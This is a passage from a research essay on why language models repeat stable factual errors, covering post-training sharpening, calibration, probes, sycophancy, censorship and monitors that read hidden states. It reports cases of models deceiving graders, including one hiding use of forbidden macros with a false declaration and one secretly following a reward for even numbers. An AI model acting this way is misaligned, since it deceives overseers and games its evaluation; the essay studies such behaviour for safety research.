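where r(a) is its reward. If raters can't check an answer and prefer the one that sounds familiar, the reward may rise with ln p(a). A reward of 4β ln p(a) produces exactly the fifth power.

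Sharpening strengthens the model's existing preference, whether or not the preferred answer is right, so it can't make a model prefer an answer that it previously ranked second. If the base model had preferred the right answer by 60 to 40, the same training would have made the mistake rare. Raising the probabilities to the fifth power would turn a base preference of only about 66 to 34 into the 29 to 1 split between Caerleon and Blaenavon.

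### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered without reasoning first were nearly always well calibrated, while post-trained models were often overconfident.

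Their explanation is based on the training loss. A base model that is 70% confident but only 60% accurate could reduce its loss just by becoming less confident, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. SFT uses the same kind of loss, but DPO and reinforcement learning don't. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the SFT-only version were better calibrated than the version trained with both SFT and DPO.

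Calibration limits how common stable errors can be. When a calibrated model gives the same answer in 29 of 30 samples, that answer should be wrong for only about one such question in thirty. If the model is overconfident at that level, more of these answers are wrong.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% but also widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1%. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's, widened the gap by another 2.7%. Simhi and colleagues similarly found that instruction-tuned models make more of their errors with high certainty.

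SFT can do harm, though. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' random choices strayed from a target distribution, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. Instruction-tuned versions strayed further than their base models, by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. The Mistral model's public description mentions only SFT, not reinforcement learning from human feedback. Additional pretraining on code did not have this effect on Qwen.

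Sharpening may also make answers depend more on wording. If one phrasing gives a 55 to 45 preference for Caerleon and another gives the reverse, raising the probabilities to the fifth power turns these into 73 to 27 and 27 to 73. Answers to each phrasing then become more consistent, but the two phrasings disagree more often. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to wording than its base model, but the tetracycline mistake that Ganesh and colleagues found was less sensitive to the prompt after instruction training.

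### When answers stop using what a model represents

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or how its answers use what it represents. He had six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, classify German texts as written by a human or an AI. The texts were students' chat messages, local newspaper articles and textbook summaries, along with AI-written counterparts. Each model read the whole text before answering, so it didn't have to recall a fact.

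Laubrock measured each model's preference as log P("AI") − log P("human"), and used a quantity from psychology, d′, to express how well this preference separated the two kinds of text:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here AUC is the same as AUROC, and z converts a probability into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. A negative value means human texts move the model towards "AI" more than AI texts do.

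Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper articles and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well, so the useful cues were ordinary features of style. The models' own answers mostly either didn't reflect these cues or reflected them in reverse. After post-training, Qwen3-8B's answers had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper articles, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.24.

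Given the same prompt, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. On average across the six model families, d′ fell by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that starts at chance, this would lower the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41. The average is more reliable than any single comparison. Across three wordings of the prompt, d′ fell by 0.29 on average, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with every wording.

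Three of the base models have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and in most cases the drop happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On the textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5 fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during SFT and barely changed afterward.

Sharpening can't explain this, because multiplying every preference by the same positive number leaves the texts in the same order, so d′ stays the same. The post-trained models' preferences did vary much more from text to text, as expected from sharpening.

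### Could a misplaced threshold explain it?

Villuri and colleagues, whose small Qwen model answered "yes" to every logical argument, attribute most of the gap between probes and answers to a badly placed threshold. They don't think preference training caused the bias towards "yes", because the base version of the same model already had it strongly, while a larger base model did not. Across 90 prompt variations, in five models, accuracy closely followed how far the threshold was from its correct position.

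Laubrock's models probably had misplaced thresholds too, since many gave the same answer to nearly every text. But moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the preferences, so it can't push d′ below zero. Something about the texts must be moving the preferences in the wrong direction. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words and a noun-heavy style as signs of AI, although the AI messages were on average less formal than the students'. Villuri and colleagues also found a reversal that moving the threshold couldn't fix. When a 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters, the AUROC of its preferences fell to 0.03 for one ordering of the options.

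A negative d′ still doesn't prove that a model represents the truth internally and inverts it in its answers. A probe trained on the newspaper articles also sorted the chats the wrong way round, with a d′ of about −0.5, because different features mark AI writing in the two genres. A model that applies the same criteria for AI style to both genres could be right about articles and wrong about chats.

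The threshold account may fit larger models better. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own chat messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Yet Opus 4.6's confidence ratings tended to be higher for AI-written messages than for others, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt.

### When post-training repairs the answers

Laubrock also tested true and false statements, some with a negation ("The city of Bokaro is not in China") and some about diverse facts. These are the d′ values for four of the models, where 4.54 is the maximum:

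| Statements | Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Probe, final | Answers, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negated | OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 4.54 | 3.10 |
| Negated | Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Negated | OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.31 | 3.80 |
| Negated | Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Diverse facts | OLMo 2 7B | 2.15 | 1.79 | 2.05 | 1.84 |
| Diverse facts | Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.95 | 1.41 | 2.09 | 1.68 |
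| Diverse facts | OLMo 3 7B | 1.89 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 1.34 |
| Diverse facts | Qwen3 8B | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.15 | 1.77 |

In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe could tell whether every negated statement was true, but the models' answers were only weakly related to the truth or tended to be the opposite of it. Post-training removed most of this disagreement in OLMo 2 and all of it in Apertus, and the change again happened during SFT.

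The results for diverse facts are the closest to the question about the Welsh town. Before post-training, the answers on these facts were already nearly as good as the probes, and the gap changed little afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that post-training routinely hides facts, although averages over hundreds of statements could conceal a few stable errors that post-training caused.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that post-training improved one model's recall of information in the prompt and worsened another's. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT cut recall failures from 194 to 58 out of 400 and raised probe accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953. In an OLMo 3 model, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code lowered recall from 0.59 to 0.51, while probe accuracy showed no clear trend.

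### Where in the model the change happens

To locate the change, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another, a technique called stitching. The results on the textbook summaries implicate the early layers. If post-training altered only the last step before the answer, the upper layers should decide the result. But Apertus with its first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the SFT model had a d′ of 0.59, slightly better than the base model's 0.43. The opposite combination scored −0.50, worse than either original, so stitching can evidently create effects of its own. For negated statements, the repair involved mainly layers 9 to 16.

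Another test, activation patching, swaps hidden states between the base and SFT models at chosen tokens. At layer 16, swapping the states of the text had almost no effect on the authorship judgments. Swapping the states of everything after the text (the question and the answer cue) transferred the whole difference between the models on the summaries. So by the middle of the network, the models differed in how later tokens used the text.

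In lower layers, the representation of the text itself sometimes changed too. In OLMo 2, moving the SFT model's hidden states for a negated statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. In Apertus, the share never exceeded 23%. "Changed readout" therefore describes most of these results well, but not all.

### Changing the training data

The supervised fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but Laubrock's search found no requests to judge whether a text came from an AI. This suggests that post-training improves the judgments it includes good examples of and may make others worse.

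Laubrock tested the idea by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles. With correct labels, d′ reached 4.28 on new articles from the same source, 2.18 on the local newspaper articles and 1.39 on the textbook summaries. With random labels, it stayed between −0.06 and 0.13 on all three.

Training on the correct labels made the models' answers on the students' chats worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.58, although a probe on the same models still reached 1.32. The answers for individual chats closely followed the scores of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the base model. Accurate training examples had thus taught the models to rely on cues that mislead in another genre, creating a disagreement between their hidden states and their answers.

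It is still unclear whether the original post-training caused harm in the same way. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the drop that Laubrock measured in the official SFT model.

### Which representations can a model put into words?

A probe can use any part of a hidden state, but a model's answer may depend on only a small part of it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, they found the direction in the hidden states that makes the model more likely to write that token now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They then split the model's representation of a concept into two parts, one built from a few of these directions and the other containing the remainder.

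The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. In one experiment, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing this part with that of another item, such as soccer's with rugby's, put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the representation was replaced instead.

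If the information that favours Blaenavon lies mostly in the remainder, a probe could find it while the model's answer stays the same. Researchers could test this by splitting the probe's direction in the same way. Post-training also affects the part that a model can put into words. After post-training, words for the assistant's reactions, such as safety concerns, appeared in that part while the model was still reading the user's message.

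### Agreeing with the user

Post-training can also reward a false answer directly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, a model can learn to endorse a user's mistake, a tendency called sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examines cases in which a model answers correctly, then changes its answer after the user disagrees. The first answer shows that the model had the right answer available, but not whether its hidden states still favour that answer when it gives in.

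*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that language models register a user's error and agree anyway. For example, a model that agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia may have detected the error, rather than failing to distinguish true claims from false ones. In twelve models from five companies, the study found that the attention heads involved in sycophancy overlapped with those that respond to false statements in general. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy stayed about the same (69% before and 70% after).

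*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) points the other way, despite its title. It measured which answer each layer would give if the model stopped there. A preference for the right answer developed in the later layers when the prompt contained no user opinion, but a strong one never formed when the prompt contained a wrong opinion. This suggests that the opinion prevents the model from settling on the truth, rather than overruling the truth after the model has settled on it. However, the method only detects answers that the readout could already produce, so a probe might still detect the truth.

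*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that, in models that reason before answering, a probe on the hidden states could predict how strongly the model leaned towards the user's wrong answer. In one model, though, a classifier given only the written reasoning did better than the probe, so the hidden states may have added little there.

Sycophancy can make a model repeat the same falsehood in every sample as long as the user's message stays the same. A user with a different opinion would get a different falsehood. Sycophancy can't explain the Caerleon example, because the question about the World Heritage Site doesn't suggest an answer.

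### When guessing pays

Grading can encourage false answers even if nobody prefers them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep making things up partly because most tests reward a guess more than an admission of uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right should answer only if

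p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k)

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know", the best strategy depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. If a wrong answer loses nothing, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among the prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

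This incentive alone leads the model to guess, and its guesses will vary if it doesn't favour one answer, as with the author of *The Kill List*. But the same grading rewards repeating the best guess. If two answers have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, always giving the first earns 0.6 points on average, while choosing between them in proportion to those chances earns only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training on right-or-wrong rewards can therefore turn varied guesses into a stable error. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with such rewards is known to worsen calibration and increase hallucination. This can all happen without the hidden states favouring the right answer, so a repeated wrong guess is not necessarily one that the model's internal states contradict.

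Changing the rules in the prompt doesn't reliably undo the habit. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open models a scoring rule and the probability that their answer was right. When the probability required by the rule rose by 0.40, the probability below which OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models declined to answer rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and in Tulu 3 models it fell.

### Falsehoods about censored topics

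Political censorship is the clearest real example of models stating falsehoods about things they can also describe correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It compared their answers to 90 questions, on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, with more than 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model. The Qwen models often refused to answer or made false claims, but sometimes answered truthfully.

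Over ten answers per question, the smaller model correctly stated 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to these subjects, it stated 73%. Like steering on TruthfulQA, this training supplied none of the missing facts, so the model must already have stored many of them.

The models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's accuracy nearly as well as the uncensored model did. Probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well for the smaller Qwen model and somewhat worse for the larger one. These falsehoods therefore come much closer than Caerleon to a confident disagreement between a model's internals and its answers.

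Not all of these false answers are stable errors. The researchers favoured questions the models sometimes answer truthfully over ones they always refuse, and a long false answer may make different claims each time. But training that consistently rewards an official position should tend to make a model repeat that position, unlike training that only rewards guessing.

### What a comparison with the base model must show

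Post-training can create a disagreement between a model's hidden states and its answers, as in Laubrock's experiment with the chats, and it can remove one, as with negated statements. Finding a stable error in a chatbot is therefore not enough to blame post-training for it. Researchers also have to put the question to the base model, using the same plain prompt for both versions because the chat template can itself affect confidence. For the Welsh town, there are three main possibilities:

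- If the base model also answers Caerleon about 29 times in 30, the mistake comes from pretraining.
- If it prefers Caerleon only slightly, post-training has sharpened an existing preference.
- If it prefers Blaenavon, post-training has reversed the order of the answers.

In the last case, a probe would still have to rank Blaenavon first after post-training. Otherwise, post-training may have changed what the model represents, and its hidden states may now contain the same mistake. Each version of the model also needs its own probe. Laubrock found that authorship probes transferred between versions with little loss when applied to the text's own tokens, but at the last token of the prompt, their d′ in the upper layers fell by 0.7 to 1.9 on average.

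On trivia, Orgad and colleagues' probe helped the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B far more than the base version, which hints that post-training widens the gap between a model's internal states and its answers. A fair comparison would give the base model the same questions that the instruction-tuned version keeps getting wrong.

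## Is this a different alignment problem from scattered guessing?

Consider two questions that a model answers correctly once in thirty attempts. One is the question about the Welsh town, with 29 Caerleons and one Blaenavon. The other is an invented, tidier version of the question about *The Kill List*. Asked who wrote a novel, the model gives thirty different names in thirty attempts, and one of them is right. A benchmark that reports only accuracy treats the two questions alike. But if the counts match the model's true probabilities, repeated attempts turn out very differently:

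| Outcome | Town | Novel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt is right | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| At least one of five attempts is right | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Two attempts disagree | 6.4% | 96.7% |
| Five attempts all give the same wrong answer | 84.4% | 0.0001% |
| Three or more of five attempts agree on a wrong answer | 99.96% | 1.0% |
| The right answer wins a vote of five, with ties broken at random | 0.04% | 3.3% |

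The 84.4% is (29/30)⁵. A user who asks about the novel twice will almost always get two different names, which is a reason to doubt both. Asking about the town twice will usually produce Caerleon both times, which the user may take as confirmation. A check that flags any disagreement among five answers would almost always catch the error about the novel, but would catch the one about the town only about 16% of the time. Voting doesn't change the chance of a right answer about the novel, but lowers it for the town from one in thirty to about one in 2,800.

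The second row shows that someone who can check every answer against a reliable source gains exactly as much from five attempts at either question. The difference between the two kinds of error therefore matters most when nobody does or can check the answers.

Ganesh and colleagues argue that scattered guesses and repeated mistakes do different harm. Answers that keep changing erode trust, confuse experts who work with the model, and let people pick whichever answer suits them. A wrong answer that stays the same spreads misinformation. Measuring uncertainty can expose scattered guesses, but repeated mistakes require outside fact-checking or better training data.

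### Rewarding agreement

Some developers train a model on the majority vote among its own answers, because this requires no answer key. The model answers a question many times and gets a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported large gains on competition mathematics with this method in *TTRL*. The method works when the most common answer is usually right.

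For the town, the most common answer is nearly always Caerleon. By the reinforcement learning formula given earlier, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/β). If β is 0.5, that is a factor of about 7.4, so training makes this stable error more stable by raising its odds from 29:1 to about 214:1.

For the novel, no name has an advantage at first, but in any batch of answers some name will come up most often by luck. If that name earns the reward, its probability rises from 3% to about 20%, making it the favourite in the next vote. If it wins twice more, and each round of training starts from the previous round's model, its probability reaches about 93%. The name still has a one in thirty chance of being right. Rewarding agreement can therefore turn a scattered error into a stable one and remove the disagreement that would have revealed it.

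In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that such training at first worked about as well as training on correct answers, but that the reward could later favour confidently wrong ones. The calculation for the novel suggests that developers should measure how often a model's answers agree before training and leave out questions on which no answer is clearly the most common, although this would not help in the case of the town.

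### Bias and variance

Statisticians have long separated errors that average out from errors that don't. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this distinction to ask how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might act so inconsistently that it pursues no goal at all. They split a model's error into two parts:

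error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors cancel out completely.

The split is easy to calculate for the two questions. Let y be a list with a 1 for the right answer and a 0 for every other answer. Let f be the same kind of list for the answer the model gives on one attempt, and f̄ the average of f over many attempts. With squared distances, one of the versions Hägele and colleagues tried, bias² is ‖y − f̄‖² and variance is the average of ‖f − f̄‖²:

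| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town | 1.87 | 0.06 | 1.93 | 3% |
| Novel | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.93 | 50% |

The total error is the same in both cases because accuracy is equal. Almost all of the town's error is bias, but so is half of the novel's, because even a perfect average of the model's guesses doesn't identify the right author. Scattered errors can therefore include bias as well as noise. Averaging can show that the model doesn't know who wrote the novel, but it can't identify the author.

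Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect of averaging in a real model. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, and bias didn't change.

Their main experiments took at least thirty samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even within a single question. When the answers to each GPQA question were split at the median reasoning length, the longer half was more incoherent, although about equally accurate. They conclude that failures on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the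 pursuit of a wrong goal.

Differences between the tasks explain much of why this seems to conflict with two earlier results. Tan and colleagues found that stable errors make up a growing share of all errors as models grow, and Althoubi found that reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike. On the general knowledge questions requiring the least reasoning, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent, which matches what Tan and colleagues found on trivia and school science. Incoherence stayed level or rose with size only on the hardest questions, and that trend was noisy. A larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, in line with Althoubi's comparison of the same model with reasoning on and off. Stable errors are thus mainly a risk when answers are short and come from memory, while scattered errors are mainly a risk when a task takes many steps.

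Bias is also not the same as a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues describe failures dominated by bias as systematic misalignment, but by their measure Caerleon is almost entirely bias, and it serves no goal that anyone has identified. In their discussion they divide bias further:

bias = bias from missing the training objective + bias in the training objective itself

This division fits stable errors better. If the training text favours Blaenavon and an association with Welsh towns outweighs it, the model has fallen short of its objective, and a better model should make fewer such errors. If most of the text repeats a myth, the model meets its objective by repeating it, so greater capability won't remove the error. Hägele and colleagues worry that errors in the objective will dominate as other sources of error shrink. They think their own tasks contained little of this kind of bias, so their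 results don't show how quickly it would come to dominate.

### Honesty and accuracy

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) distinguishes a truthful system, which avoids stating falsehoods, from an honest one, which states what it believes. An honest system can still state falsehoods if its beliefs are wrong, and a dishonest one can be right by accident. Better training data can improve accuracy without affecting honesty.

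The MASK benchmark applies this by comparing what a model says under pressure with how it answers neutral questions. Larger models were more accurate on it but not more honest. The benchmark would probably count Mistral-7B-Instruct as honest but inaccurate on the Welsh town, because the model answers Caerleon without any pressure. On the novel, its answers to neutral questions would give different names, so there would be no belief for a later statement to contradict.

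Using the probe's ranking would lead to the opposite conclusion about the town. Whether the model counts as honest therefore depends on how someone measures its beliefs. The low scores for the Volvo answers show that such a ranking can reflect only a weak preference.

Evans and colleagues suggest a standard that avoids part of this difficulty. They would hold AI systems responsible for "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. We can apply this standard without settling what the model believes, as long as we can tell whether it had usable information. By this standard, a contradicted error is worse than a stable error that the model's internal states agree with, because a simple probe can find evidence against the contradicted error in the model's own computation. The censored Qwen models are the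 clearest case, since they could accurately judge many of their own false answers when the answers appeared to come from another model.

But negligence applies to scattered errors too. A model that gives thirty different names for an author has plenty of evidence that any one of them is probably wrong, and could say so. Declining to answer in that case is arguably easier than avoiding the mistake about the town.

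### Eliciting what a model represents

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a deeper reason to treat errors that a model's internal states contradict separately from scattered guessing. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. If a thief tampers with a camera, the footage may look normal even though the AI's internal state represents the theft. People could train a "reporter" to answer questions from that internal state, but they can only label situations they understand.

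A reporter that translates what the AI represents would do as well in training as one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give the same answers wherever people can judge correctly and differ only where people are fooled, which is where a reporter is needed.

A probe is a simple reporter trained on labels that people supply. People can label the Welsh town question correctly by checking the list of World Heritage Sites. A probe that tracked a well-informed person's beliefs would rank Blaenavon first, and so would one that tracked the truth, so success on this question can't show which of the two a probe has learned. Common myths are a better test, because most people get them wrong and the truth is known. The best test would train a probe on labels from people who believe the myths, then check whether it reproduces their mistakes or corrects them. Mallen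 and colleagues' experiment with models trained to err for "Bob" comes close, but it used correct labels from "Alice".

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates three kinds of claim that someone might make about a model's internal state:

- claims about the text the model has read, which anyone can check against the text;
- claims about what a hidden state contains;
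- claims about the whole process, such as what the model plans or intends.

Only claims about the text can be checked without solving the problem that Christiano and colleagues describe. That excludes claims about hidden states, such as "the model ranks Blaenavon above Caerleon," and claims about the process, such as "the model is hiding Blaenavon." A probe's score does not support the second claim.

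Hidden states can favour the correct answer even when a model's outputs scatter, since Orgad and colleagues' probe also brought large gains on questions with more than ten different answers. Stable errors differ in that they give no outward sign of a problem. People can tell from the varied answers about the novel that they should look further, but only the internal measurement would alert them to the error about the town. If they couldn't look up the answer, they would have to decide whether to trust that measurement.

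### Ordinary failures of recall

The main argument against treating this as a separate alignment problem is that most of these errors don't involve an aim. People also repeat a wrong name for years and recognise the right one when they hear it. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that models are similar, since they often recall a stored fact after reasoning or when they see the original passage. If the Caerleon error is of this kind, it belongs with other problems of memory and search, and saying "the model's internals disagree with its answer" makes it sound more sinister than it is.

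A related argument is that the two kinds of error lie on a continuum. If a wrong answer has a probability of 50%, five attempts all give it about 3% of the time. At 80% the figure is 33%, and at 97% it is 86%. There is no natural cutoff, so researchers choose the thresholds. A lower temperature, or post-training that sharpens the model's output distribution, can move an error from one category to the other without changing which answer is most likely.

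Ganesh and colleagues avoid claims about what a model knows, because users face much the same harm whether an inconsistent model has a fact but struggles to produce it or is merely guessing. The same reasoning applies to stable errors, since a patient who receives the wrong drug is no better off if a probe ranked the right one first.

Better recall or better calibration might also reduce both kinds of error. Doubling the temperature would lower the odds for Caerleon from 29:1 to about 5:1, and two attempts would disagree about 26% of the time instead of 6%. This is a crude fix because it would unsettle right answers as much as wrong ones. A properly calibrated model would be less certain only where it is often wrong. Calibration wouldn't give the model the correct answer, Blaenavon, but it would turn many stable errors into scattered ones, which existing alarms can detect.

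Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks facts up before answering, addresses the lack of knowledge more directly. It can help whether the model repeats one mistake or makes many different ones. Ganesh and colleagues found that it reduces hallucinations overall but adds a new source of inconsistency, because small changes in wording can change which documents the system retrieves. Some stable errors may therefore become scattered ones.

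These arguments are persuasive about causes, since the evidence from association, myths and recall gives no reason to think an ordinary factual mistake has a purpose behind it. They are less persuasive about oversight, because the two ends of a continuum can still need different treatment, and an alarm based on disagreement works at only one of them. The argument from a common cure is also a prediction. The models with the lowest error rates today achieve them largely by declining to answer, which helps least with the mistakes a model is sure of.

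### What would mark deception?

If a false answer serves a purpose, it should change when the purpose does. Someone who suspects deception can keep the factual question the same and change what the model stands to gain, who is asking, or what goal it has been given. Let P(a | s) be the probability of the false answer a in situation s. The quantity of interest is

D = |P(a | s₁) − P(a | s₂)|

where the false answer would pay off in s₁ but not in s₂. D needs a baseline, because models change their answers for trivial reasons. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, an irrelevant preamble was enough to turn right answers into wrong ones. So the change in incentive has to make clearly more difference than neutral rewordings of about the same length.

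Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case in which a model's answer depended on a reward. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd one. When the researchers altered the model's hidden states to represent a penalty instead of a reward, odd answers became much more common. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

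A more serious example comes from a training run of Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro in a task that forbade them, then added a line to its program declaring that it had not. When a tool translated the model's hidden states into text, the text referred to a presumed grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. This false statement has an audience and a benefit, and no one has found either in the Caerleon example.

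In another case, an internal contradiction could be mistaken for a plan to deceive. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code-running tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its hidden states referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered a discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of its computation supported this interpretation. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that result more than on the tool's.

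They also report a failure that resembles Caerleon more closely, in a much larger model. When working through a mathematics problem, Opus 4.6 sometimes reached 24 repeatedly but kept writing 48 as its answer. The contradiction is visible in the model's written working, so no probe is needed to find it. The researchers had suspected that the model memorised the problem with a wrong answer attached. If so, faulty training data would have caused the repeated falsehood, and the model would have had nothing to gain from it.

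Nobody has reported a test of this kind for the Welsh town example. If the model still answered "Caerleon" about 29 times in 30 whether the prompt came from a pupil, a tourist office or an examiner who deducts points for errors, that would be strong evidence against the model having an aim. A change in that rate wouldn't prove it has one, because a new audience can also bring new associations.

### Would a confession reveal it?

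In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer, on request, with a confession, a separate account of whether it had complied with its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the original answer, so the model had little incentive to hide one. In tests that covered hallucination, scheming and attempts to cheat the grader, the model often confessed to faults that its answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

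The method suits the false line about macros, where information about the fault is available but the usual incentives discourage reporting it. It helps much less with a mistake the model doesn't recognise, because a model that believes Caerleon is correct can write a sincere confession that reports no error.

Contradicted errors fall between these cases. The hidden states contain evidence against the answer, but a confession may miss it because the model writes the confession through the same readout that produced the mistake. On the Volvo question, Gemma-2-9B answered that BMW was correct when asked directly, so its confession would probably have supported BMW too. In other cases, asking a model to check an answer recovered much of what the probe found, and training on confessions might recover more.

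Scattered errors are in principle easier for a model to disclose, since it only has to report that it was guessing. It can report this honestly even when it can't identify the novel's author.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

How to treat a stable error depends more on its cause than on how often it recurs:

| Cause | What the internals may show | Test that separates it | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
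| Association | A preference for the right answer if the model learned the fact, and none if the common fact crowded it out | Remove the misleading words from the question and see whether the right answer returns | More training text on the rarer fact, or decoding that subtracts the effect of the cue |
| Common myth | Usually the myth as true, but sometimes as false or only as widely believed | Compare the error with documented beliefs, and probe for truths that few people accept | Better training text, or checking answers against an outside source |
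| Post-training | The right answer still first, while the outputs of the base and final models differ | Give the base model the same plain prompt, then vary reward and audience | Change the examples or rewards that caused the shift |
| Missing knowledge | No reliable preference for the right answer | See whether reasoning, the original passage or a list of options brings the answer out | Retrieval, or training the model to decline |

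The causes can combine. An association may make Caerleon slightly more likely than the other answers in the base model, and post-training may turn that small difference into a stable error. In that case, changing the post-training would make the answers more varied without making Blaenavon the most likely one.

It makes sense to test for missing knowledge first, because steering, probes and better prompts can only bring out what the model has stored. Failing to find the fact doesn't prove it is absent, but it makes retrieval the safer choice. The wrong remedy can also do harm. If the hidden states represent a myth as true, choosing answers by probe will return the myth and make it seem more authoritative. Training a model to decline is unreliable when the false answer rests on a strong association. The Llama model that learned to refuse some prompts declined those that had produced associated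 hallucinations about as rarely as those it had answered correctly.

Laubrock's comparisons show that post-training can change how answers use a representation without any sign of a goal. A false answer belongs with the macros only if a separate check shows that it also follows the reward or the audience.

### Monitors that turn hidden states into text

The second column of the table assumes that someone can read the hidden states. A probe answers one question, which its designer has to think of in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, a natural language autoencoder, instead writes a free description of a hidden state. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser turns the hidden state h into a short text, and a reconstructor tries to recover h from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match. The researchers report the quality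 of the match as

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average hidden state)

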